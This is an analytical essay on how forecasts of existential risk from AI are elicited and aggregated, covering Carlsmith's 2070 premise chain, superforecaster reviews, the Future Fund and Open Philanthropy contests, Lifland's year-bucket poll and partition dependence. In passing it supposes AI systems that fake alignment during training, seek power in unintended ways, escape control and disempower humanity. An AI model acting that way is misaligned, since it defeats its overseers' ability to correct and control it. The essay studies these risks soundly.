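Michael Dickens raised a different difficulty, which Greg Colbourn quoted in the comments on the Future Fund's post. The fund spent money to reduce the risk from AGI, so its existence and the prize both lowered the probability it was asking about. A high estimate would lead the fund to spend more, which would make the estimate too high.

Suppose the risk is 30% if the fund does nothing, and the fund's spending lowers it by one percentage point for every five points in the fund's estimate of the risk. If the fund estimates the risk at 30%, its spending lowers the risk to 24%. If it estimates 24%, it spends a little less, and the risk is 25.2%. The estimate matches the resulting risk only at 25%.

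The effect of one grantmaker was probably far smaller than this, but the same reasoning applies to companies and governments, which may do much more if they come to think that AGI is dangerous. An ordinary conditional probability includes all of these reactions. Beckstead confirmed that his arrival probabilities also allowed for the possibility of a major slowdown caused by policy, conflict or safety concerns.

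Colbourn thought it much easier to argue for a risk above 35% "as things stand", meaning with no appreciable further progress in AI safety research or governance. Another commenter objected that this sounded like asking about AGI invented tomorrow, which would not be a useful prediction. Colbourn agreed that the two would be equivalent if there were no progress at all. His question is legitimate and perhaps helpful to a funder, because its answer shows how bad things would be without further effort. But the fund asked a different question with a different answer, and an entrant who confused the two could overstate the risk considerably. Two months later the fund no longer existed, so any allowance in Beckstead's 15% for its future grants was out of date.

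### How entrants handled the dates

Another commenter on the Future Fund's announcement said a persuasive answer to the risk question would give a probability of AGI and a risk for each year, then combine them into a single figure for AGI by 2070. It would also show that small changes in timelines made little difference to the result. Neither contest required this, and entrants used their own methods.

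One Future Fund entry used a Bayesian network, a model in which each proposition has a probability that depends on the propositions feeding into it. Without assuming AGI, the estimated risk of catastrophe from a misaligned system was 1.7% by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, it was 5.3% and 11.2%. The Future Fund's threshold for a half-million-dollar prize was 7%, which falls between the two conditional figures, so whether the analysis supported the required change of view depended on the deadline for the catastrophe. The fund's wording set no deadline, which favours the higher figure.

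It is not entirely clear what the higher figure is conditional on. Dividing the unconditional risk by the conditional risk gives 32% for 2070 and 58% for 2100. These look like the model's probabilities of AGI by each date. If so, the conditional risk for 2100 probably assumes AGI by 2100, even though the entrant's summary gives the condition as AGI by 2070.

Alex Bates, who also wrote for the Future Fund competition, noticed that Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070 while the fund's question does not. Bates kept Carlsmith's chain of steps, removed the deadline, and asked 42 people for a probability at each step. Bates did not tell them to assume AGI by 2070. Seven expected AGI after 2070 and three expected it in 2070, but their risk estimates did not differ significantly from the others', so Bates kept their answers. The result is closer to a risk given AGI at any date than to a risk given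 AGI by 2070.

Bates then combined the answers into many synthetic forecasts and took their geometric mean, which was about 1.6%. Ordinary averages of the survey answers were somewhat higher than the Future Fund's 15%. Rheingans-Yoo objected that a geometric mean is the wrong way to combine the risks of different possible worlds if the aim is to estimate a subjective probability, as the prize required.

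The objection is correct. Suppose there is an even chance that we live in a safe world, where the risk is 1%, or a dangerous one, where it is 25%. Out of 200 futures, 100 of each kind, we would expect 26 to end in catastrophe, so the probability is 13%, the ordinary average of the two risks. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.01 × 0.25, or 5%, and anyone who accepted bets at those odds would expect to lose money. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% fell below the 3% mark for the largest prize, but an ordinary average of the same answers would have given the fund little reason to lower its estimate.

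The objection does not undermine Bates's other conclusion. If most plausible worlds are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous, we more likely than not live in one where the risk is below 3%, even though the overall probability is much higher. A funder would then have good reason to pay for research into which kind of world we live in, as Bates recommended.

### The winners and what they showed

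Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six:

- First prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets are not expecting AGI within 30 years, and to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI capabilities that leaves safety measures behind.
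- Second prizes went to David Wheaton, who put the default chance of deceptive alignment below 1%, and to Zach Freitas-Groff, who used reference classes, or groups of comparable cases, to estimate the chance of an AGI catastrophe or takeover. (Deceptive alignment means that an AI behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later.)
- Third prizes went to Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably existentially safe, and to Bates.

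Only the essay on markets is mainly about timing. Wheaton, Pope and Cohen each dealt with a particular mechanism or training method, and the probability of one mechanism doesn't give the probability of existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070. Even if deceptive alignment has a chance below 1%, an AI system could still escape control in some other way. The Future Fund's rules would have required them to show how much their arguments changed the overall probability, whereas Open Philanthropy's judges could reward the arguments directly.

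Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its report on the 2022 tournament, more than any essay received. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

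Schukraft warned against reading too much into the choice of winners, which some readers took as a sign that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about AI. The judges did not endorse every argument, and they liked some essays for arguing clearly for conclusions the judges rejected. A different panel could reasonably have picked different winners, and Schukraft cautioned researchers against treating the list as a guide to the most promising topics.

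When a reader asked how the contest had changed the organisation's views, Schukraft said he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as having moved the judges very much overall. The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their existing views, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than they were. Other readers asked for the panel's new probabilities, or at least the arguments that had changed someone's mind, neither of which Schukraft's announcement gave. The published range for the risk given AGI by 2070 is still the one from before the contest, about 5% to 50%.

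## A deadline in every premise: Carlsmith's 2070 chain

Entrants in the two contests could take AGI's arrival as given when they estimated the risk, but Carlsmith estimated the probability of arrival first. He split the argument for catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six probabilities. The first premise is that by 2070 someone could build what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, able to plan, and strategically aware. The other five premises have the same deadline.

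| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
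| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Dividing the final 5.1% by the 65% for premise 1 gives 7.9%, which is Carlsmith's implied risk of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible by then. This is the closest figure in the chain to an answer to the contests' question, but "feasible" is a weaker condition than "arrives", because companies might be able to build such systems and choose not to.

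Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios outside the six premises, such as a developer deploying an APS system by accident. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence that APS systems are coming can't explain all of that increase. Even if premise 1 were certain, the product would be 7.9%, and adding two points would bring it to only 9.9%. He must also have raised his probabilities for some of the later premises or given more weight to scenarios outside the chain.

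Expecting APS systems sooner could have raised Carlsmith's probabilities for the later premises, because it leaves more time for a catastrophe before 2070. Other forecasters' timelines were getting shorter. Carlsmith had cited a Metaculus forecast from April 2021 that gave a 54% chance of human-machine parity by 2040. By September 2023, that forecast was above 90%, according to a *Summary* of a shorter version of his report.

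### Late arrivals run out of time

If APS systems became feasible in 2069, the chain would count a catastrophe only if someone built and deployed them, they did a trillion dollars of damage, and humanity permanently lost power, all within about a year. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before failures become that damaging. Like any estimate with a fixed deadline, the figure therefore understates the danger from systems that arrive late.

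The deadline affects some premises more than others. Premises 4 and 5 describe events that take time, so they are less likely to come true by 2070 if APS systems arrive late. The date hardly affects premise 6, which is a judgement about how bad an outcome would be. Premise 3 compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks, and it could be true in 2040 but false in 2060 if safety research goes well. Carlsmith notes that fifty years is a long time to make progress on this. A lower probability on premise 3 for late arrivals would reflect a real reduction in danger, whereas a lower probability on premise 5 might reflect only how little time was left before 2070.

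A shared deadline also makes the premises depend on each other in a way respondents can easily miss. A hypothetical forecaster might think APS systems are equally likely to become feasible in 2040 or 2065, and accept premises 2 and 3 in both cases.

| APS systems feasible in | Trillion-dollar failure by 2070 | Disempowerment by 2070, given that failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 60% | 50% |
| 2065 | 20% | 10% |

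Her answer to premise 4 should be 40%, the average of 60% and 20%. Premise 5 is conditional on that failure, and APS systems came in 2040 in three quarters of the futures where it happens. Her answer to premise 5 should therefore be 3/4 × 50% + 1/4 × 10%, or 40%. If she forgets to revise her view of the arrival date, she will weight 50% and 10% equally and answer 30%. Her two answers will then multiply to 12% instead of 16%.

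A low probability of catastrophe by 2070 can also be mistaken for confidence that humanity will be safe. Carlsmith gave a 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe, but 35 of those percentage points came from futures in which nobody can build APS systems by 2070, where the danger may only be postponed. Nate Soares, who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to a 77% chance of catastrophe. Fifteen of his remaining 23 points also came from APS systems not being feasible in time.

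Carlsmith said that a later deadline would raise his estimate. Assuming that APS systems are feasible would also raise it, by making premise 1 certain, but would leave the 2070 deadline in place for the later premises. Moving the deadline to 2100 would make premise 1 more likely and also allow more time for the later premises.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims without the 2070 deadline, beginning with the development of the relevant systems "in the not-too-distant future". That works for organising evidence about each claim but would work badly for collecting probabilities, since one respondent might take the phrase to mean 2035 and another 2100.

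### The superforecasters' reviews

In 2022 the Future Fund started a project to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding through a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment. The superforecasters first worked alone, in September 2022. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could work together and challenge each other's views, and other superforecasters added forecasts. A final round followed in May 2023. Except for the product, each figure in the last column below is the median of everyone's latest forecast at that point.

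| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failure | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
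| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The best argument for a chain is that it shows where people disagree. The superforecasters' final estimate was 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%, even though they thought it more likely than he did that APS systems were coming and that they would be hard to align. Putting their answers for the first three premises into his chain would double his total. Putting in their answers for the last three would divide it by 49, with premise 5 alone accounting for a factor of eight. The disagreement is mostly about what happens after systems start to misbehave, so evidence about timelines would do little to resolve it.

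In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith said that he had moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' numbers. He hadn't found most of the written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such distant questions. He also regarded premise 6 as substantially a matter of ethics, which seems right. This affects the result, because someone who accepted the panel's medians for the first five premises but kept Carlsmith's 95% for premise 6 would get 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

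Premise 4 also counts only damage from AI systems seeking power that nobody intended them to have, so it excludes an attack by people using obedient AI. The final medians for the first four premises multiply to about a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure of this kind by 2070. In a separate exercise, the median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 70% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, and one way for an event to qualify was to cause $100 billion in damage. Those forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

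### One panel, two forms of question

Good Judgment also asked the panel directly about AGI, and the median forecasts were a 12% chance that it exists by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. (The first two match the figures that *Futures of Intelligence* gives for a panel of 43 superforecasters, so they are almost certainly the same forecasts and shouldn't count twice.) Assuming AGI exists by 2070, the panel gave a median probability of 6% that losing control of it will cause humanity to go extinct or have its future potential drastically curtailed by 2200.

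The panel gave risk estimates of 1% and 6% in answer to two very different questions.

| | The chain | The supplementary question |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival event | APS systems are feasible to build | AGI exists |
| Treatment of arrival | Respondents estimate its probability | Respondents assume it |
| Deadline for catastrophe | 2070 | 2200 |
| Number of steps | Six, plus a total | One |
| Route to catastrophe | Deployed systems seek power, do vast damage, then disempower humanity | Any loss of control of AGI |
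| Outcome | Disempowerment that amounts to an existential catastrophe | Extinction or drastically curtailed potential |

Converting between joint and conditional probabilities removes only the difference in how the questions treat arrival. If we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 6% risk given AGI give a joint probability of 2.4%, compared with 1% from the chain. Dividing that 1% by the 80% chance of feasible APS systems gives a conditional risk of 1.25%, compared with 6%. The estimates differ by a factor of 2.4 in the first comparison and almost five in the second. These factors are different because the two arrival events have different probabilities.

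Several explanations could account for the remaining difference. Perhaps APS systems are dangerous only in futures that also have AGI. The chain's 1% would then fall entirely within the 40% of futures with AGI by 2070. That would make the risk by 2070 given AGI 2.5%, and the other 3.5 points could come from catastrophes between 2070 and 2200. Or the definition of arrival may hardly matter, and the later deadline may explain nearly all of the difference. Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament's follow-up survey tripled their figure when the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200, so an extension of 130 years could easily have an effect of this size. The panel might also have given a higher figure to any single direct question, even one with a 2070 deadline.

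The 80% and 40% for arrival raise a similar problem. Carlsmith called them "technically" compatible because the thresholds differ, but wondered whether the differences justified so large a gap. An APS system only has to outperform people at some tasks that bring power, and premise 1 is true once building one is feasible. AGI usually implies a much wider range of abilities, and the forecast here requires it to exist. Superforecasters' answers can depend heavily on the definition. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports a 50% chance from the persuasion tournament that "advanced AI" exists by 2060. Under the Future Fund's definition of AGI, the figure in the follow-up survey was only 13% by 2070.

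To find out what caused the gap between 1% and 6%, Good Judgment would have needed to change one feature at a time. One group of superforecasters could have answered the chain as written, a second the chain with a 2200 deadline, a third the chain with AGI in place of APS systems, and a fourth a single question with everything else unchanged. Without a comparison like this, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the definition, the deadline or the number of steps.

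### Multiplying the reviewers' own numbers

A spreadsheet of the September 2022 reviews lists answers from 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it labels AI experts. Each was supposed to give probabilities for six premises and an overall probability, so a reader can check whether the six multiply to the total. Three can't be checked exactly, because one left a premise blank, one gave a total of "less than 1%" and one gave two different totals. Of the other 18, 13 match to within rounding. The first row below shows one of those 13, Expert 3, and the other rows show the five that don't match.

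| Reviewer | Premises 1 to 6 (%) | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 3 | 90, 60, 70, 30, 70, 98 | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| Expert 4 | 67.5, 72, 70, 7, 5, 6 | 0.007% | 5% |
| Expert 9 | 90, 80, 95, 40, 15, 10 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Expert 10 | 91.5, 89, 49, 0.054, 29, 78 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 60, 95, 50, 50, 20, 98 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 85, 95, 100, 100, 20, 99 | 16% | 12% |

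A total that matches the product of the premises is weak evidence that a forecast is good, since most of these 13 reviewers probably got their totals by multiplying. A total above the product isn't necessarily a mistake, because the premises describe one route to catastrophe and a reviewer may want to add others, as Carlsmith did. That could explain Non-expert 1's extra two points. It is a poor explanation for Expert 4, who would have to think that more than 99% of the risk comes from outside the chain. Non-expert 6's total of 12% contradicts premises that multiply to 16%, because the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one route.

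Expert 4 and Expert 9 each gave a total equal to their answer to premise 5. Non-expert 10, the reviewer with two totals, gave "20% or around 0%". Their answer to premise 6 was 20%, and the product of their six answers was about 0.0002%. This may be coincidence, but some reviewers seem to have given a probability that assumed the earlier premises were true, when the survey asked for one that did not assume them.

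Expert 10's mismatch may come from averaging rather than from the reviewer's error. This reviewer answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged each pair of answers for the spreadsheet. Multiplying the averaged premises gives a different result from averaging the products. For example, if two premises are both 10% under one definition and both 90% under the other, the products are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Averaging first makes both premises 50%, and their product is 25%.

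Correcting these errors by replacing the totals of Experts 4 and 9 with their products would lower the average of the 18 totals from 2.6% to 1.5%, but the median only from 0.25% to 0.2%.

### Why the medians don't multiply

The final medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, yet the median total was 1%. This could happen even if every forecaster's answers were coherent, because the middle forecaster on one premise is often not the middle forecaster on another. In the two hypothetical groups below, each of the three people answers two premises and multiplies the answers correctly.

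| | First person | Second person | Third person | Product of medians | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10% × 10% = 1% | 10% × 90% = 9% | 90% × 10% = 9% | 10% × 10% = 1% | 9% |
| Group 2 | 10% × 90% = 9% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 90% × 10% = 9% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 9% |

In Good Judgment's September 2022 results, the product of the medians was 0.9%, three times the median total of 0.3%. By May 2023 the product had fallen to 0.2%, while the median total had risen to 1%. An analyst who looked only at the products would conclude that the discussion made the panel much less worried, but the totals suggest that it became more worried. Some of the change may also come from superforecasters who joined after the first round. It is safer to multiply each person's premises first and then take the median of the results.

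### Whether many steps push the answer down

Critics of chains worry about what they call the multiple-stage fallacy. People are often reluctant to give very high probabilities, and multiplying the premises together compounds the effect. Suppose each of six premises deserves 97%, for a product of 83%. A respondent who gives each premise 90%, because she never goes higher, will get 53%. If the organiser then splits each premise in two and she still gives 90% every time, her answer drops to 28%, although she has no new information.

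Carlsmith acknowledged this problem, along with the difficulty of imagining that the earlier premises are true, and added an appendix with a shorter version. He gave its three premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%, close to his original figure. He didn't think this did much to rule out bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The agreement is also unsurprising because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions.

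His stronger reply is that asking for the conclusion directly can cause the opposite mistake. People answering a single vivid question about AI taking over the world may overlook how many separate things have to go wrong first. Some events do depend on several conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

A chain of premises doesn't have to produce a low number. Soares got 77% from three premises and Carlsmith got 5% from three, so the number of steps can't explain their disagreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Open Philanthropy's reviewers, used all six premises, and his answers multiply to 44%. But his stated total was 65%, and he also raised the multiple-stage worry. The researcher Rohin Shah put his own numbers into the chain before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He said in the Alignment Newsletter that he had probably set premise 4 too low and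 that his figure would now be nearer 4%.

Soares also argued that Carlsmith should have split survival into steps rather than catastrophe, because if disaster is the default, many things must go right for humanity to survive. If survival depends on four conditions, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of survival is 41% and the risk of catastrophe is 59%. Forecasters who are reluctant to give high probabilities will overestimate the risk in a chain like this. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether the organiser asks about the steps to catastrophe or the steps to safety.

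In its survey, Good Judgment asked reviewers whether the product of their six premise probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly to a catastrophe in which all six premises are true, and if so in which direction. This question keeps the definition and the deadline fixed, so it is a much better test than comparing the 1% with the 6%. But reviewers answered it after working through the premises, when many had already calculated a total. A direct estimate from people who had not yet seen the premises would be more informative.

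## Year buckets: risk for each period of arrival

In a September 2022 thread, Lifland asked his readers how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe would be if AGI arrived in each of five periods: before 2025, from 2025 to 2030, from 2030 to 2040, from 2040 to 2060, and after 2060. The thread had a slider from 1% to 99% for each period. Lifland knew of many earlier surveys about AI risk or AI timelines, but of none that had asked how the risk varied with the timelines.

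He didn't define AGI, and a reader who asked for a definition got no answer. Another reader asked whether his forecasts implied that a misaligned AGI would certainly cause an existential catastrophe. He replied that he wasn't confident the first misaligned AGI would, especially if "AGI" meant something fairly weak. Two respondents could therefore give very different figures for the same period just because one of them had a weaker system in mind.

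### Lifland's own answers

Lifland posted his own forecasts four minutes after opening the thread, and labelled them exploratory.

| AGI arrives | Risk if so | Chance of arrival then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.80% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.40% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.10% |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45% |

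The total matches the overall risk of about 50% that he started from, but this is a weak check because he had that figure in mind when he chose the other numbers. The arrival probabilities add up to 100% without a row for AGI never arriving, so either he was certain that AGI would come eventually, or his 38% for "after 2060" includes some futures without it. If 10 of those 38 points belonged to futures without AGI, which carry no risk from it, the total would be 4.5 points lower, at just under 46%.

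He based such a gentle slope on the ways things might go well. He thought that in 10% of all futures, making AI safe would turn out to be fairly easy. In another 20%, researchers would succeed through hard technical work, without much help from governments or from agreements between developers. In a further 20%, the technical work would succeed because coordination also slowed AI down, giving people plenty of time to study systems that were informative but too weak to cause a catastrophe.

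Lifland thought a later arrival would make little difference if safety is easy. In the second case it would probably help, by giving researchers more time and letting their field grow, although they might also have less time with powerful systems to study. In the third case he wasn't sure whether it would help or hurt. The leading developers by then might care less about safety, which would make coordination harder, but there would probably have been more warning shots. He concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

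His risk figures fall by exactly five points from each period to the next, although the periods get longer. He may think that each later year reduces the risk by less, or he may have picked a starting figure and subtracted a convenient amount each time. He said he was translating his intuitions into numbers very roughly.

### What the respondents answered

Forty-five people, including Lifland, used at least one slider. Two of them seem to have answered from two accounts and are counted once each. Daniel Kokotajlo reported that he had voted twice before he realised that the EA Forum and LessWrong versions of the thread shared a single poll. His two sets of answers are identical. The other person's two sets match for the first two periods but then differ, ending at 40% and 21% for AGI after 2060. If both sets came from one person, that person's answers to the same question differed by a factor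 of almost two, so small differences between respondents probably mean little.

The medians below leave out Kokotajlo's second vote and the other person's lower set of answers.

| AGI arrives | Number of answers | Median | Median of the 31 who answered every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 38 | 86% | 85% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 40 | 72% | 75% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 41 | 65% | 63% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 39 | 45% | 46% |
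| After 2060 | 40 | 34% | 35% |

Keeping the lower set instead would reduce the final 34% to 31%.

A small part of the fall in the medians comes from different people answering for different periods. Joel Becker, Katja Grace and a respondent called weeatquince skipped the first period and gave no risk above 12% for any other period. Jeffrey Ladish gave 87% for the 2030s but nothing for later periods, and Oliver Habryka's account gave 87% for 2040 to 2060 but nothing after that. The early periods are therefore missing some low answers and the late periods some high ones, which makes the decline look steeper. The last column uses the same 31 people for every period. Their median falls by 50 points, compared with 52 for everyone, so the missing answers explain very little of the overall decline. They matter more between the first two periods, where the median drops by 14 points for everyone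 but by 10 for the 31.

The medians also hide how differently individuals think the date matters.

| Respondent | Before 2025 | 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quintin Pope | 7% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Lifland | 65% | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Kokotajlo | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| MinusGix | 95% | 85% | 65% | 35% | 20% |
| sbowman | 25% | 18% | 15% | 35% | 45% |

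Pope, who later won a first prize in Open Philanthropy's contest, thought the risk was low whenever AGI came. His estimate falls by almost half, a larger proportional drop than Lifland's, but that is only three percentage points. For someone wondering how many futures a delay might save, the points matter more than the proportion: on Pope's figures, moving AGI from the late 2020s to after 2060 would prevent a catastrophe in 2 futures out of 100, and on MinusGix's in 65. (This treats the difference between the periods as an effect of the delay itself, which it may not be.)

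The respondents sbowman and Matthew van der Merwe thought late arrival was more dangerous than early arrival. Van der Merwe's answers rise from 28% before 2025 to 63% after 2060, with two periods left blank. Of the 31 people who answered for every period, only sbowman gave a higher figure for the last period than for the first. The median respondent's estimate fell by 49 points.

All the respondents were readers of two sites where people worry about AI, and they chose to take part, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed in 2022. They do show that people who agree that AGI soon would be extremely dangerous can disagree widely about how dangerous it would be in fifty years.

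### The Metaculus version

The Metaculus question made from the thread has nearly the same periods. In November 2025 the forecasts displayed there were as follows.

| AGI arrives | Metaculus forecast | Median in Lifland's thread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2022 to end of 2024 | 50% | 86% |
| 2025 to 2029 | 50% | 72% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 28% | 65% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 16% | 45% |
| 2060 to 2099 | 15% | 34% |

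The Metaculus forecasts are lower than the thread's in every period, but the two groups agree fairly well on how much the date matters. From the second period to the last, the odds of catastrophe fall by a factor of five in the thread and almost six on Metaculus. Most of the drop on Metaculus comes by the 2040s, and its forecasts are nearly flat after that, while the thread's median keeps falling.

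It is hard to say why the levels differ. The forecasters were different people, and those on Metaculus could revise their answers for three years after activity in the thread had stopped. The last period is also different. On Metaculus it stops at the end of 2099, which gives forecasters a rough idea of the world to imagine, whereas "after 2060" in the thread has no end date. But anyone who wants to repeat Lifland's sum with the five Metaculus periods needs to add a sixth for arrival from 2100 onward.

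Metaculus plans to resolve the question at the start of 2125. If only catastrophes before then count, AGI that arrives later again has less time to cause one. AGI arriving in late 2099 would have 25 years, compared with 95 for AGI arriving in 2030.

### What a single cutoff would have missed

A single question about the risk given AGI by 2060 could hide large disagreements between Lifland and MinusGix. Their risks differ by 25 points for AGI in the late 2020s and by 15 points, in the other direction, for AGI in the 2040s and 2050s. But if MinusGix shared Lifland's arrival probabilities, averaging their risks over the first four periods, weighted by those probabilities, would give 54% for Lifland and 56% for MinusGix.

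Separate figures for each period also let an analyst change the timelines without asking anyone again. With Lifland's arrival probabilities from 2022, his own overall risk is 50% and MinusGix's is 42%. If AGI looked much closer, with a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, 30% in the 2030s, 5% from 2040 to 2060 and 5% later, Lifland's total would rise to 57% and MinusGix's to 73%, making MinusGix the more worried of the two. This calculation keeps their risk estimates for each period fixed. Those estimates may well have changed by 2026, which only a new survey would show.

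### How timelines still get in

Dividing the years into periods reduces the influence of a respondent's timelines on her answers but doesn't remove it, because she still has to average the risk over the years within each period. Two people who agree about the risk in every year can therefore give different answers. Their answers can't differ by more than the risk changes within the period, so narrow periods keep the gap small. Lifland used narrow periods for the near future and wide ones later, which makes sense because few people can say how 2043 would differ from 2048. But his widest period, after 2060, was also the one he thought most likely.

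In the LessWrong comments, a respondent with short timelines pointed out a problem that is harder to fix. Their risk estimates for the last two periods were higher than they had expected. They had often said that humanity would probably be fine if the researchers with longer timelines were right, and they still believed it. But AGI could arrive in twenty years without those researchers having been right. For example, a frightening accident in 2025 might lead to a ban that held for fifteen years, until North Korea built AGI anyway. By then computing would be cheaper and AI might improve much faster once development resumed, so the respondent thought such a world would be more dangerous than one in which AGI came late simply because it was difficult to build.

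The effect on the answers can be large. Suppose everyone agrees that AGI in the 2040s or 2050s carries a 70% risk if it comes after a broken ban and 30% if it was just hard to build. Someone who had expected AGI by 2030 might see a 60% chance that such a late arrival would mean a broken ban, and would answer 54%. Someone who had always expected AGI around 2050 might put the chance of a broken ban at 10%, and would answer 34%. Dividing the period into single years wouldn't help, because the two respondents' different timelines would still lead them to explain the arrival date differently. An organiser could ask about the two kinds of delay separately, but this would require more questions.

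### Unlikely and expired periods

Lifland gave AGI before 2025 a 1% chance when he opened the thread. That period had the highest median risk estimate of the five, so a reader looking for a striking number would probably quote it. But Lifland's answer for that period hardly affects his overall estimate. Answering 95% instead of 65% would have raised his total from 50.45% to 50.75%. Some respondents sensibly didn't move the slider for that period.

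AGI didn't arrive before 2025, so the forecasts for that period can't be checked against an outcome. In November 2025, the Metaculus page still displayed 50% for it, beside the figures for periods that remain open. Anyone who averaged the five figures, or quoted the 50% as the current risk from imminent AGI, would be using a forecast whose condition is already false.

As with a cutoff, the time left in a period shrinks as the years pass. By December 2026, only about three of the five years in "2025 to 2029" were left. An organiser who wants comparable figures from year to year could define periods by their distance from the survey, such as "within three years". The calendar years covered would then change with each survey, making it harder to check whether people had come to think AGI arriving in 2035 would be safer.

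### How the choice of periods changes the answers

Psychologists have found that the probabilities people give depend on how the possibilities are divided up, an effect known as partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, ran five studies of it, covering both separate events and continuous quantities. They suggested that people start by giving every listed category an equal share, then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, who are trained in probability, still showed it.

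Splitting a range into smaller categories can raise the total probability people give it, even when they bet money. Caltech described an experiment in which its economist Colin Camerer and colleagues had volunteers trade claims on how many playoff games the Miami Heat basketball team would win in 2006. One group could bet on 4 to 7 wins or on 8 to 11 wins, while another had a single category of 4 to 11. The first group's prices for the two narrower ranges added up to a higher probability than the second group's price for the whole range. The volunteers knew which categories the other groups were trading, so they had little reason to treat their own as a hint about what was likely. The researchers found similar effects in 153 prediction markets run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs.

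A recent replication suggests that the effect is real but varies with the subject. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated several older experiments with 603 Americans, changing only the wording of a question. One question asked whether Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. The median probability that it would not be was 72% when the wording suggested two possibilities (Sunday or not) and 85% when it suggested seven (one for each day). The effects were generally weaker than in the original experiments, and a question about share prices showed no effect.

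For AI forecasts, partition dependence applies most directly to the arrival probabilities, because forecasters must divide them among the periods. Two of Lifland's five periods were before 2030, so an equal split would put 40% there, compared with his actual 9%. Merging those two periods would reduce the equal-split figure to 25%. Suppose a forecaster shares Lifland's beliefs about arrival, but each probability she reports gives four-fifths weight to her own belief and one-fifth to an equal split. She would report a 15% chance of AGI before 2030 with five periods and 12% with four.

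How much this distorts her overall risk depends on how steeply her risk changes with the year of arrival. With Lifland's risks, the five-period version would raise her total from 50.5% to 51.4%. With MinusGix's risks, it would raise her total from 42.3% to 45.8%, because the bias moves probability from the safe later years to the dangerous early ones. The one-fifth pull is an assumption, and nobody knows the right figure for people who have thought about AGI for years.

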